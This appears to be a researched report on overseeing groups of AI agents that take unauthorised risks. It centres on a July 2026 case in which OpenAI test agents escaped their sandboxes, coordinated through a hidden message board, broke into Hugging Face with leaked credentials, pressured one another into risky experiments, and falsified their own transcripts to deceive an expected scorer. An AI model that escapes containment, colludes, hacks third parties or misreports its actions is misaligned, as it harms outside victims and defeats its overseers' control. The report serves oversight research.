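# Oversight of multi-agent AI systems that take unsanctioned risks on behalf of a group

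## What counts as an unsanctioned risk taken for a group

To benefit a group, AI agents working together can take risks that nobody authorised. The group may be the agents themselves, the company that runs them, or the people who use them. Such a risk differs from an ordinary malfunction because every agent involved may be working well, and from ordinary misuse because it can arise without an outsider asking for it. Oversight means keeping the agents' activity visible to the people responsible for them, so that those people can understand it and step in. This is already hard with one agent and becomes harder with many, because there are more actions and messages, and the reasons for any one action may be spread across several agents.

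### Agents, principals and authority

Here, an agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, observes the result and continues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a model answering a single prompt. The software around the model turns its text into actions and returns the results to it. That software may also contain checkpoints, where the run waits until someone approves the next action.

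A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Two copies of the same model count as two agents if each runs with its own task and context. A hundred agents working on unrelated jobs are not a multi-agent system if nothing one does affects another. Agents can affect one another without conversing, for example through a shared file. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

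A principal is a person or organisation for whom an agent acts and from whom it gets its authority. An agent can have more than one principal. If an employee asks an assistant agent to book a flight, the employee is a principal, and so is the employer whose travel policy limits what the employee can ask for. Authorisation is the set of actions, resources and purposes that a principal has permitted. The definition includes purposes because an agent can exceed its authorisation while using access it was given. For example, an agent given a key to a customer database to answer one customer's question is not authorised to use that key to look up somebody else.

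Delegation is the passing of a task from one agent to another, with or without the authority to do it, and many problems arise from not settling whether that authority passes too. Reid and colleagues recommend that authority narrow at each step, with each agent receiving only the permissions its task needs, and that no agent pass on authority it does not have. Language models are poor at enforcing this on their own because developers generally do not train them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the right to give it. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore ask an agent that has it to act, and the second agent may comply. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which predates language models.

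In a designed hierarchy, a coordinator (an agent that assigns work to other agents) splits up a job, hands out the parts and collects the results. The structure is clear, and the coordinator is an obvious place to put a limit. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare outside coding tools. But agents working for different employees could still encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases, where there is no such hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each can treat the other as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when the others are long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Agents can also find one another against their developer's design. *Brief independent investigation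 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so before some 700 of them joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

### Four tests

An unsanctioned risk is a chance of harm from an action that no one with the authority to allow it has approved. The risk counts as taken for a group only if several agents contribute to the action and they act for a group's benefit.

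Under the harm test, an action counts as a risk if it creates a chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. Judging by results alone would clear every group whose risks have not yet caused harm. An agent that deletes a backup without permission has created a risk even if nobody ever needs the backup. An action with a one in a hundred chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of $500 when it is taken, even if no money is lost.

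Permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. Another agent's approval does not count unless a principal gave that agent the power to approve. A user's request does not count if the user has no right to the thing requested, and a company cannot authorise its agents to enter another company's servers, however clear the instruction. Approval after the event only settles who pays for any damage, and the action remains unsanctioned. Vague instructions are harder to judge. "Do what it takes to keep this customer" gives some permission, but people in the same office may honestly disagree about how much.

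*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This rule is useful for the contribution test. If the action would still have happened in much the same form without the other agents, the group is incidental. A contribution can be small (a password, a piece of advice, an approval that should have been a refusal), and the agent that makes it need not know what the combined contributions will lead to.

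Benefit is the hardest of the four to establish because it sounds like a question about motive. Reid and colleagues warn that words such as "planning" and "colluding", when people apply them to agents, describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects and do not imply human-like intent. The same caution applies to benefit. An investigator can ask who stood to gain if the action succeeded, and can read the agent's stated reasons in the transcript, which records the actions in one agent run and, where kept, the agent's written reasoning. The written reasoning is evidence but not proof, because a model's stated reasons can differ from the strategy it acts on.

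"Group" can refer to three different beneficiaries. The first is the agents themselves, as when one agent lowers its own chance of success to help others pass their tasks. The second is the organisation they serve, which gains revenue or saves time. The third is a set of users. For example, a hospital's scheduling agents might open restricted records to get a whole ward of patients seen sooner. The distinction matters for oversight because it changes who has a reason to object. If the agents benefit and their principal loses out, the principal will want to know. If the organisation benefits, the manager who should notice the breach has less reason to object, because it has improved their figures. Users who benefit are also unlikely to complain, and the risk may fall on other people.

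### Four invented cases

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a faulty program without changing the tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. Nobody permitted the change, and it could cause harm if the program goes into use. But the agent acted alone, for its own score, so the case falls outside this report's subject, though it is a serious problem with a large literature of its own. The same is true if fifty copies of the agent cheat in the same way without affecting one another. That would be a correlated failure, which may do more damage than a conspiracy but involves no interaction between agents to oversee.

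In the next case, a phone company has separate agents for support, billing and retention. Each agent may credit a customer up to $50 without approval. The company also caps total credits at $100 per customer per year, and only the finance director can lift the cap. When a customer threatens to leave, all three agents offer a $45 credit. The customer stays, but the credits total $135, which is $35 over the cap. Across 10,000 such customers, the excess comes to $350,000.

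This case qualifies. Each payment was within the limit of the agent that made it, but nobody with the authority to approve the total had done so. Three agents contributed, and they acted to keep customers for the company. The finance director was entitled to decide whether keeping a loyal customer was worth $35, and the agents' payments took that decision away from her, even if the company came out ahead, as it perhaps did. The case also qualifies if no agent knew what the others had paid, because none of the tests requires knowledge. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, use a similar example to explain what they call an interaction failure, the breach of an organisation-wide rule to which an exchange between agents contributed. The case also illustrates the point about testing that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent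 Systems*, that a set of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

In another case, a fraudulent customer persuades a travel agency's booking agent to ask a refund agent for money due to other travellers, and the refund agent pays. The case meets the conditions on harm, permission and contribution, and the mechanism is again the confused deputy. It does not qualify, because the benefit goes to one thief. The test is slightly weak here, since if the thief had nine partners, a "set of users" would gain and a literal reader could include the case. It would still belong elsewhere, because the people giving the orders chose the risk and the agents only carried it out. The remedies are those for misuse, namely verifying who is asking and refusing harmful requests.

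In the last case, a firm runs a dozen research agents on separate questions. One has a login to an expensive database, which the firm issued for that agent's task alone. The agent notices from a shared folder that several others are stuck because they lack the same data, so it leaves the login there for them, and they use it. The firm may now face a large bill or a breach of its licence, and because several agents appear in the database's logs under one name, it will struggle to work out which of them did what. No one permitted the sharing. Several agents took part, and the gain went to the agents as a group, since the one that shared the login got nothing for its own task. This case meets all four tests and is the clearest of the examples. In the language of delegation, the first agent tried to pass on an authority that it had no right to give. If no other agent had used the login, sharing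 it would still have been a risk, but one taken by a single agent.

### Why good coordination can be the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three modes, according to what the agents' objectives are and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination means that agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour. In their experiment, two models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, long since superseded, but two competent human drivers could make the same mistake.

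Conflict is any outcome among agents with different but overlapping objectives that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. The standard example is overuse of a common resource. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture and an allowance for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

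Collusion is unwanted cooperation, and the word usually refers to secret cooperation at someone else's expense, such as price-fixing between firms that ought to compete. Hammond and colleagues extend it to agents whose interests were compatible from the start but who are "jointly misaligned". The research agents with the shared login fit this broader meaning, since they weren't competing and hid nothing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a narrower definition that fits them even better, in which agents collude when they coordinate to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them individually.

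The phone company case is harder to classify. If its three agents didn't know about each other's payments, the excess looks like miscoordination, and a shared running total would probably prevent it. If they knew about the cap and divided the money so that each stayed under its own limit, the same payments are collusion, and a running total would only help them divide the money more exactly. A hard block on any payment above the cap would stop both. Unsanctioned risk-taking for a group therefore overlaps with collusion but isn't identical to it, and an overseer may not be able to tell from the record which failure occurred.

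Much of the engineering effort in multi-agent systems goes into making agents coordinate better. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which roughly one failure in three came from miscoordination between agents, and they recommend fixed formats for the messages agents pass to each other. But clear messages and a sensible division of labour help a group whether or not its actions are sanctioned. The research agents would have been less dangerous if they had been worse at sharing. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

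*Institutional AI* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination more sharply from collusion and conflict. It treats miscoordination as a true failure that technical standards can reduce. Collusion and conflict, it argues, follow from what the agents stand to gain, and under some conditions agents will drift towards them whatever their safety training. The claim about drift assumes, but does not show, that language models act as maximisers of a fixed utility. Even without this assumption, better communication gives agents no reason to refrain from a forbidden action that would help the group.

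Many proposals for safe AI have one system criticise or supervise another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these may fail if the two learn to cooperate. Any oversight of agent groups has to account for that possibility, and it relies mostly on three mechanisms. A challenge right is a recognised power to object to a proposed action, with a stated effect such as delay, review or a halt. A cross-check is a review of an action or claim by an agent or person other than the one that produced it. An escalation procedure is a rule that sets which events must go to a higher authority, who that authority is, how fast they must be referred, and what stops in the meantime. It differs from risk escalation, which is the growth over time of the risks a group accepts.

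## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and several hundred of the agents in the test broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI had limited each agent to one practice target, and it had no authority to let them enter another company's servers. Many agents contributed to the break-in, and what they hoped to learn from it would have helped them all. The case therefore meets the four criteria for an unsanctioned risk taken for a group.

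Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the other at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They covered 26 June to 13 July and had to use other AI agents to read most of the transcripts, so many of their figures are estimates. OpenAI's own technical report focuses more on security and covers events from the spring until late July.

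### The test and the shared service

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents.

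The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, which OpenAI ran on its own systems. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages. It also served many agents at once without keeping their activity separate, so one agent could see traces of what others were doing.

About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist with its work and to collaborate with other agents.

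### Notes between agents, May to early July

The agents' first messages to each other were requests for missing files. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links it could not open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. On 13 May more agents found such notes and began adding their own, and over time the notes became a message board.

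By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, but the main elements of that attack were already present in May, in ordinary training work unrelated to cyberattacks.

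On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. They kept it for more than a week and used the board to share commands, results and credentials. Their activity overloaded Artifactory, which went down on 4 July. While repairing it, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken it over. They removed the shared credential, blocked the route the agents had used and put a rebuilt copy into service on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed the next day.

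The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people in charge of the response had not realized how much the agents were communicating. It did not change the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using improvised channels, so the model probably still tended to look for places to leave messages.

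### The attack, 8 to 13 July

An agent that was stuck on its ExploitGym task started the new board. The agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after the task, had concluded after hours of work that the flaw it was supposed to use could not produce the flag. It had also noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents would see their names. On the evening of 8 July (all times are UTC), it put a request for help in a folder name.

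Other agents soon found the request and copied the method. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July agents took over a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, which gave them freer access to the internet. That morning PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked as if it might contain records from a similar test, and asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. An agent called 38148c took up the search. At about 09:40 on 10 July it found working credentials exposed online and posted them for everyone.

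Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and shared it, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. Participation rose quickly from about a fifth of the agents on the board. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 got a Hugging Face server to run its commands, and the agents spread from there. They ran code on 41 of the site's production workers, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several groups of servers.

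About 700 agents took part in the attack, or 58 per cent of the 1,200 that used the board, but many of the 1,200 were probably not running at the time. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started joined it, which is a better measure of the group's influence.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so the process cannot have been a response to it. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

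On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents, no longer running, had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face attack, but it means that stopping every agent in a group may not be enough if the group's tools and credentials stay where new agents can find them.

### Why the agents went so far

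Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. These programs were included unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

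The 93 per cent is a share of tasks, not messages, so it does not measure how much of the traffic came from agents with unsolved tasks. Still, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved (93/198 divided by 7/700). If the makers' estimate holds for all 898 tasks, between 270 and 360 of them are impossible, well above the 198 that no model had solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have found the right flags for some impossible tasks by other means.

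Agents given an impossible task would do less damage if they gave up after an hour, but many of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had budgets large enough to run for days. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part in it, as one would expect if agents try the permitted routes first and turn to others when those run out. Long budgets also meant that agents were still running when useful discoveries arrived from elsewhere.

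One cause was a mistake about how OpenAI would score the test. Within hours of the board's first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected their transcripts to reveal this. From then on, the group worked mostly on ways to satisfy or deceive the scorer they expected.

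OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, confirms that the extra effort did not improve their scores. In many cases, agents continued the attack on Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

The imagined scorer also gave agents with different tasks a reason to work together. The answer to one task is of little use to an agent working on another, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Agents could contribute to it without knowing anything about each other's targets. If they had not been mistaken about the scoring, they might have continued to use the board just to swap flags.

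### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI redacted). PHASEONE10841, whose budget was running down, sent it a file of notes on everything the board had discovered. PHASEONE[big] then delegated three projects to other agents. The first aimed to replace the target programs with versions in which the intended flaw could be exploited. The second aimed to change the records of what agents had done, and the third to interfere with the scoring.

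PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator without being appointed by any principal, and it had no evident means of forcing other agents to obey. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from around 20 per cent on 9 July to 5 per cent by 11 July as other large coordinators took over. These estimates are uncertain because they combine two ways of deciding which messages counted as assignments.

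Work from PHASEONE[big] reached more agents than its own message count suggests, because agents that accepted an assignment often handed parts of it to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received such work, directly or through other agents. With a sample this small, the share of the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. Even at the lower figure, many agents were working on a plan whose origin they may not have known. An overseer who checked only who gave each agent its latest instruction would have missed how far the plan had spread.

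The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY, among others, assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the intrusion. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some agents, to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ones that ran the test targets. When they found none, it appeared to lose interest. Removing PHASEONE[big] on 10 July would therefore have disrupted much of the group's work but might not have prevented the attack, which grew out of a search that PHASEONE10841 had started.

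The agents also developed their own working methods. At least two independently set up personal mailboxes, and the practice spread after the second attempt. Agents posted HOLD and VETO messages to stop one another from interfering with shared work. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Such a signature shows that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

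The group was still not especially efficient. Agents duplicated one another's work and overwrote shared files. When the virtual machines they ran on began to reset in waves, one agent announced a schedule for the next wave based on very little evidence, and it was wrong. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a fellow agent had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking the queue. The group got as far as it did despite this waste partly because it could keep working after losing members.

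### Self-risking experiments

Some of the board's questions could be answered only if an agent risked failing its own task to gain information for the group. Wijk and colleagues call this a self-risking experiment. One early case concerned the machine resets, which interested the group because a reset might load a modified target. An agent urged another, called 53927, to try an action that might trigger a reset or might crash it permanently. Agent 53927 agreed, announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Its transcript ends immediately after the experiment. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

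The most elaborate experiments concerned the scorer. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how OpenAI scored the answer. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board once scoring began. The program could not help the agent that set it up, and a fault in it might have interrupted the scoring and caused that agent to fail the task. Several agents tried it anyway on 9 July. A few got a signal back, which showed that the idea worked but revealed almost nothing about the scorer.

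PHASEONE[big] then made the project a priority. It appointed other agents as recruiters and told them to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take part. All the attempts on 10 July seem to have failed. Early on 11 July a recruiter found the agent URI23816B, and a dozen or more others offered it suggestions and code. After URI23816B submitted its task, its program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their own programs more precisely.

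Recruiters sometimes pressured agents. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to take down its own target, which would almost certainly have made it fail the task, and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A recruiter told it to keep its word, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would "save hundreds". KAM1196A's reasoning ends with a decision to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it did. Agent 49903 instead deleted its own program minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the risk of the experiment was perhaps more than 20 per cent and that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases.

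Recruiters looked for poisoned agents with little budget left because those agents had little chance of passing to give up. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 agents, for a total expected gain of 0.3 passes. If the agent running it had to give up its own chance of passing, an agent with a 50 per cent chance would lose more than the group gained, but one that put its own chance at 2 per cent would lose much less. A group that wants as many passes as possible would therefore prefer the second agent.

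The calculation was wrong in practice because its inputs were wrong. A poisoned agent had the correct flag, and under OpenAI's actual scoring its chance of passing by submitting it was close to 100 per cent. The gain to the others was close to zero, since there was no transcript check for them to defeat. The group had persuaded its members to give up passes they could have had for information that nobody needed. They acted on a belief that none of them had tested in the simplest way, by submitting the flag to see whether it passed.

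### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. The clearest example is the experiments on the scorer. A lone agent that left a program behind would have stopped running before the result came in, but the board let the result reach agents that could still use it. The same applies to the attempts to take down a target, because each agent had only one target and could not get it back.

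A group of agents can also repeat an experiment that ends the run of any agent that tries it. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of producing something useful. If 30 agents each try once and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 79 per cent. Testing a single copy of a model would therefore be a poor guide to what many copies could find out together.

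The other advantages of working as a group were differences of degree. Agents could pass on their notes before their budgets ran out, and one agent's discovery saved hundreds of others from having to make it. The intrusion passed between agents in this way, from the one that found the credentials to those that reproduced the first breach and then to JAN183411. A single agent might have managed every stage, but it would have taken longer, giving people more time to notice.

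The investigators did not test whether isolated agents with the same total budget would have done as well at the same goals, so the claim that the group was better overall remains unsettled. They also note that the group never found a general way past the scorer during the period they studied, and that some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their aims. The argument that some experiments need more than one agent does not depend on a comparison with isolated agents.

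### Where the two reports differ

Wijk and colleagues wrote their report without seeing OpenAI's technical report, and the two disagree on several points. They write that 38148c found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, since Wijk and colleagues had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and took some technical details of the attack from the companies.

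The reports also disagree on when the board started. OpenAI lists the first message after the rebuild at 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at around 23:00 and mention a smaller board that was active about five hours earlier. They also say PHASEONE10841 discovered how to create folders about seven hours before it asked for help, which would be at about 16:00. OpenAI may have counted one of PHASEONE10841's test folders as the first message.

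The disagreement about motive matters more. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI agent classify 100 of the attackers by main motive. It chose learning about the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30, although the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI comes closer to this view in its shorter account, which acknowledges that many agents continued because of the check they imagined. Protecting the answers better would not have removed the motive to learn about the scorer, because the agents had been able to generate the flags since the first night.

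Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but neither report establishes whether they are. The answer matters for oversight because an agent that can change its transcripts can mislead reviewers who rely on them.

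### The dispute over what the case means

People formed opinions about the attack in July, before either report was available. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it the first attack by an autonomous agent and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives also pressed for more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A Platformer columnist argued in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the attack's implications.

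In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's July announcement as public relations first and an apology second. His suspicion is reasonable, because a company that sells AI models may gain from a story about how capable they are. But the August reports contain much that reflects badly on OpenAI, including the warning signs its staff had missed since May. Outside investigators wrote one of the reports. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, although AI agents did most of the reading. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

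OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but in the technical report it also describes it as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events. It names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Reward hacking means seeking the score by unintended means, as when an agent looks up an answer instead of working it out.

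A more reassuring view is that the causes were mostly ordinary and have known remedies. The test contained broken tasks, the sandboxes had a flaw, and OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it uses elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can make agents more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

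A successful attack on an outside company may be rare, but the unauthorised coordination on message boards that made this one possible seems to have been fairly common. Agents set up boards in May and again after the July rebuild, when two appeared on the same day. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly behaved similarly.

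Reward hacking is also an incomplete explanation. It accounts well for an agent that cheats to pass its own task, but less well for one that risks failing so that others can pass. Some volunteers thought they had little to lose, which makes their choice less surprising. But EARLY[big] had a very large budget left when other agents talked it into an experiment on the scorer, and many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. OpenAI's fourth pattern, the adoption of goals from other agents, has to explain this behaviour. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate, and the willingness to help may have the same source. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this remains a hypothesis.

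The case would be just as serious if its causes were ordinary. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* says that people used to dismiss arguments about AI by saying they required "magical" amounts of money and computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. Broken tests and badly isolated services are ordinary too, and other organisations will have them.

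Even a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of misbehaving may be too little when so many agents run at once. Suppose that 20,000 agents take part in a test, that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, and that the rest will find any board that is started. At least one board is then almost certain. If better safeguards cut each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance of a board falls to about 18 per cent per test, but the chance of at least one board over five such tests is still 63 per cent.

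## How being in a group changes the risks agents accept

An agent may accept a risk in a group that it would decline alone. Psychologists have documented several ways this happens in people, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeated many of the classic experiments with language models. Agents often reach the same outcomes as people but through different processes, and some familiar human effects are weak or absent. Adding agents can also make a group more dangerous even if no agent's behavior changes, because each extra agent is another that might act. Limiting what agents see of one another may help if they influence each other, but it does little if the danger comes from the number of agents.

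### Conformity

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to judge the length of lines after several other people, all working for him, had given the same plainly wrong answer. The volunteers gave the same answer about 32 per cent of the time. When just one of the others answered correctly, the rate fell to 5.5 per cent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes the two explanations psychologists usually give. People may treat the others' answers as evidence (informational influence), or they may want to fit in (normative influence).

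Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted Asch's design for 12 open-weight models, using tasks that ranged from comparing lines to science questions and logic puzzles. The models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer, and they switched from their own answer to it in 13.3 per cent of trials. That is less than half the human rate, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Asking the models to reason before answering halved their rate to 6.7 per cent.

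A peer that gave the right answer made almost no difference to whether an agent disagreed with a wrong majority if the peer belonged to the same group as that majority. An overseer therefore cannot assume that one dissenting agent will make it easier for the others to disagree, as one dissenting person often does.

Much of what looks like conformity may not depend on the presence of other agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open-weight models a question, inserted six lines that asserted a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines named no speaker, the models changed 66.5 per cent of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4 per cent, and attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4 per cent. When the models were only asked to double-check, they changed 10.3 per cent. Most of the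 effect came from the repeated text, and naming speakers increased it only when they were experts.

The large gap between 13.3 and 66.5 per cent also shows how much the result depends on the test. Hu and Qu used models with at most 9 billion parameters and pushed each one towards the wrong answer it already found most plausible. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared agents with people and found the opposite of Soffer and colleagues. In group discussions of a card-selection task, agents moved towards their peers' choices more strongly than people did. Following a majority with a worse answer just once could turn an agent group's gain from discussion into a loss.

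Repetition matters on a message board, where many agents can post the same claim without adding evidence. The July agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts could have spread this way, but nobody has tested whether it did.

### Discussion and polarisation

Group polarisation is the tendency of discussion to push people further in the direction they already lean. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes an event in Colorado at which liberals moved left after discussing three political issues with one another, while conservatives moved right. If agents behaved the same way, a group slightly inclined to take a risk could decide to take a larger one after discussing it.

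*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports no such effect in groups of language-model agents. Across 24 versions of the experiment, discussion moved opinions by an average of −0.09 points on the rating scale, with a standard deviation of 0.56. If the versions are independent, the standard error is about 0.11, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. Opinions moved noticeably in some versions, but not in a consistent direction. Prompting agents to express their values made them discuss more but did not make them more extreme.

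In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents play a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players chose one of nine locations. The further out they went, the larger the reward and the greater the chance that a predator would catch them. They played 120 rounds alone and then 60 in pairs. Each pair foraged midway between its members' choices and shared the result equally. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers prompted some to be cautious, some neutral and some risk-seeking.

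Paired agents moved towards each other's choices, as people do, but the cautious agent moved further, whereas among people the bolder partner did. Alone, cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average and risk-seeking ones 7.2. Mixed pairs averaged 5.7, which is riskier than the midpoint of about 5.1. Pairs of two risk-seekers moved slightly towards safety, from 7.2 to 6.9, which is the opposite of polarisation. These results suggest that the danger lies more in bold agents leading cautious ones to take more risk than in bold agents encouraging each other.

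Okada and colleagues also found that people tended to compromise in return when a partner moved closer to them, but detected no such response among agents. About 42 per cent of the agents gave their partner's outcome no positive weight. The study used only one model, and the agents' attitudes to risk came from prompts, so it cannot show how agents in general behave in pairs.

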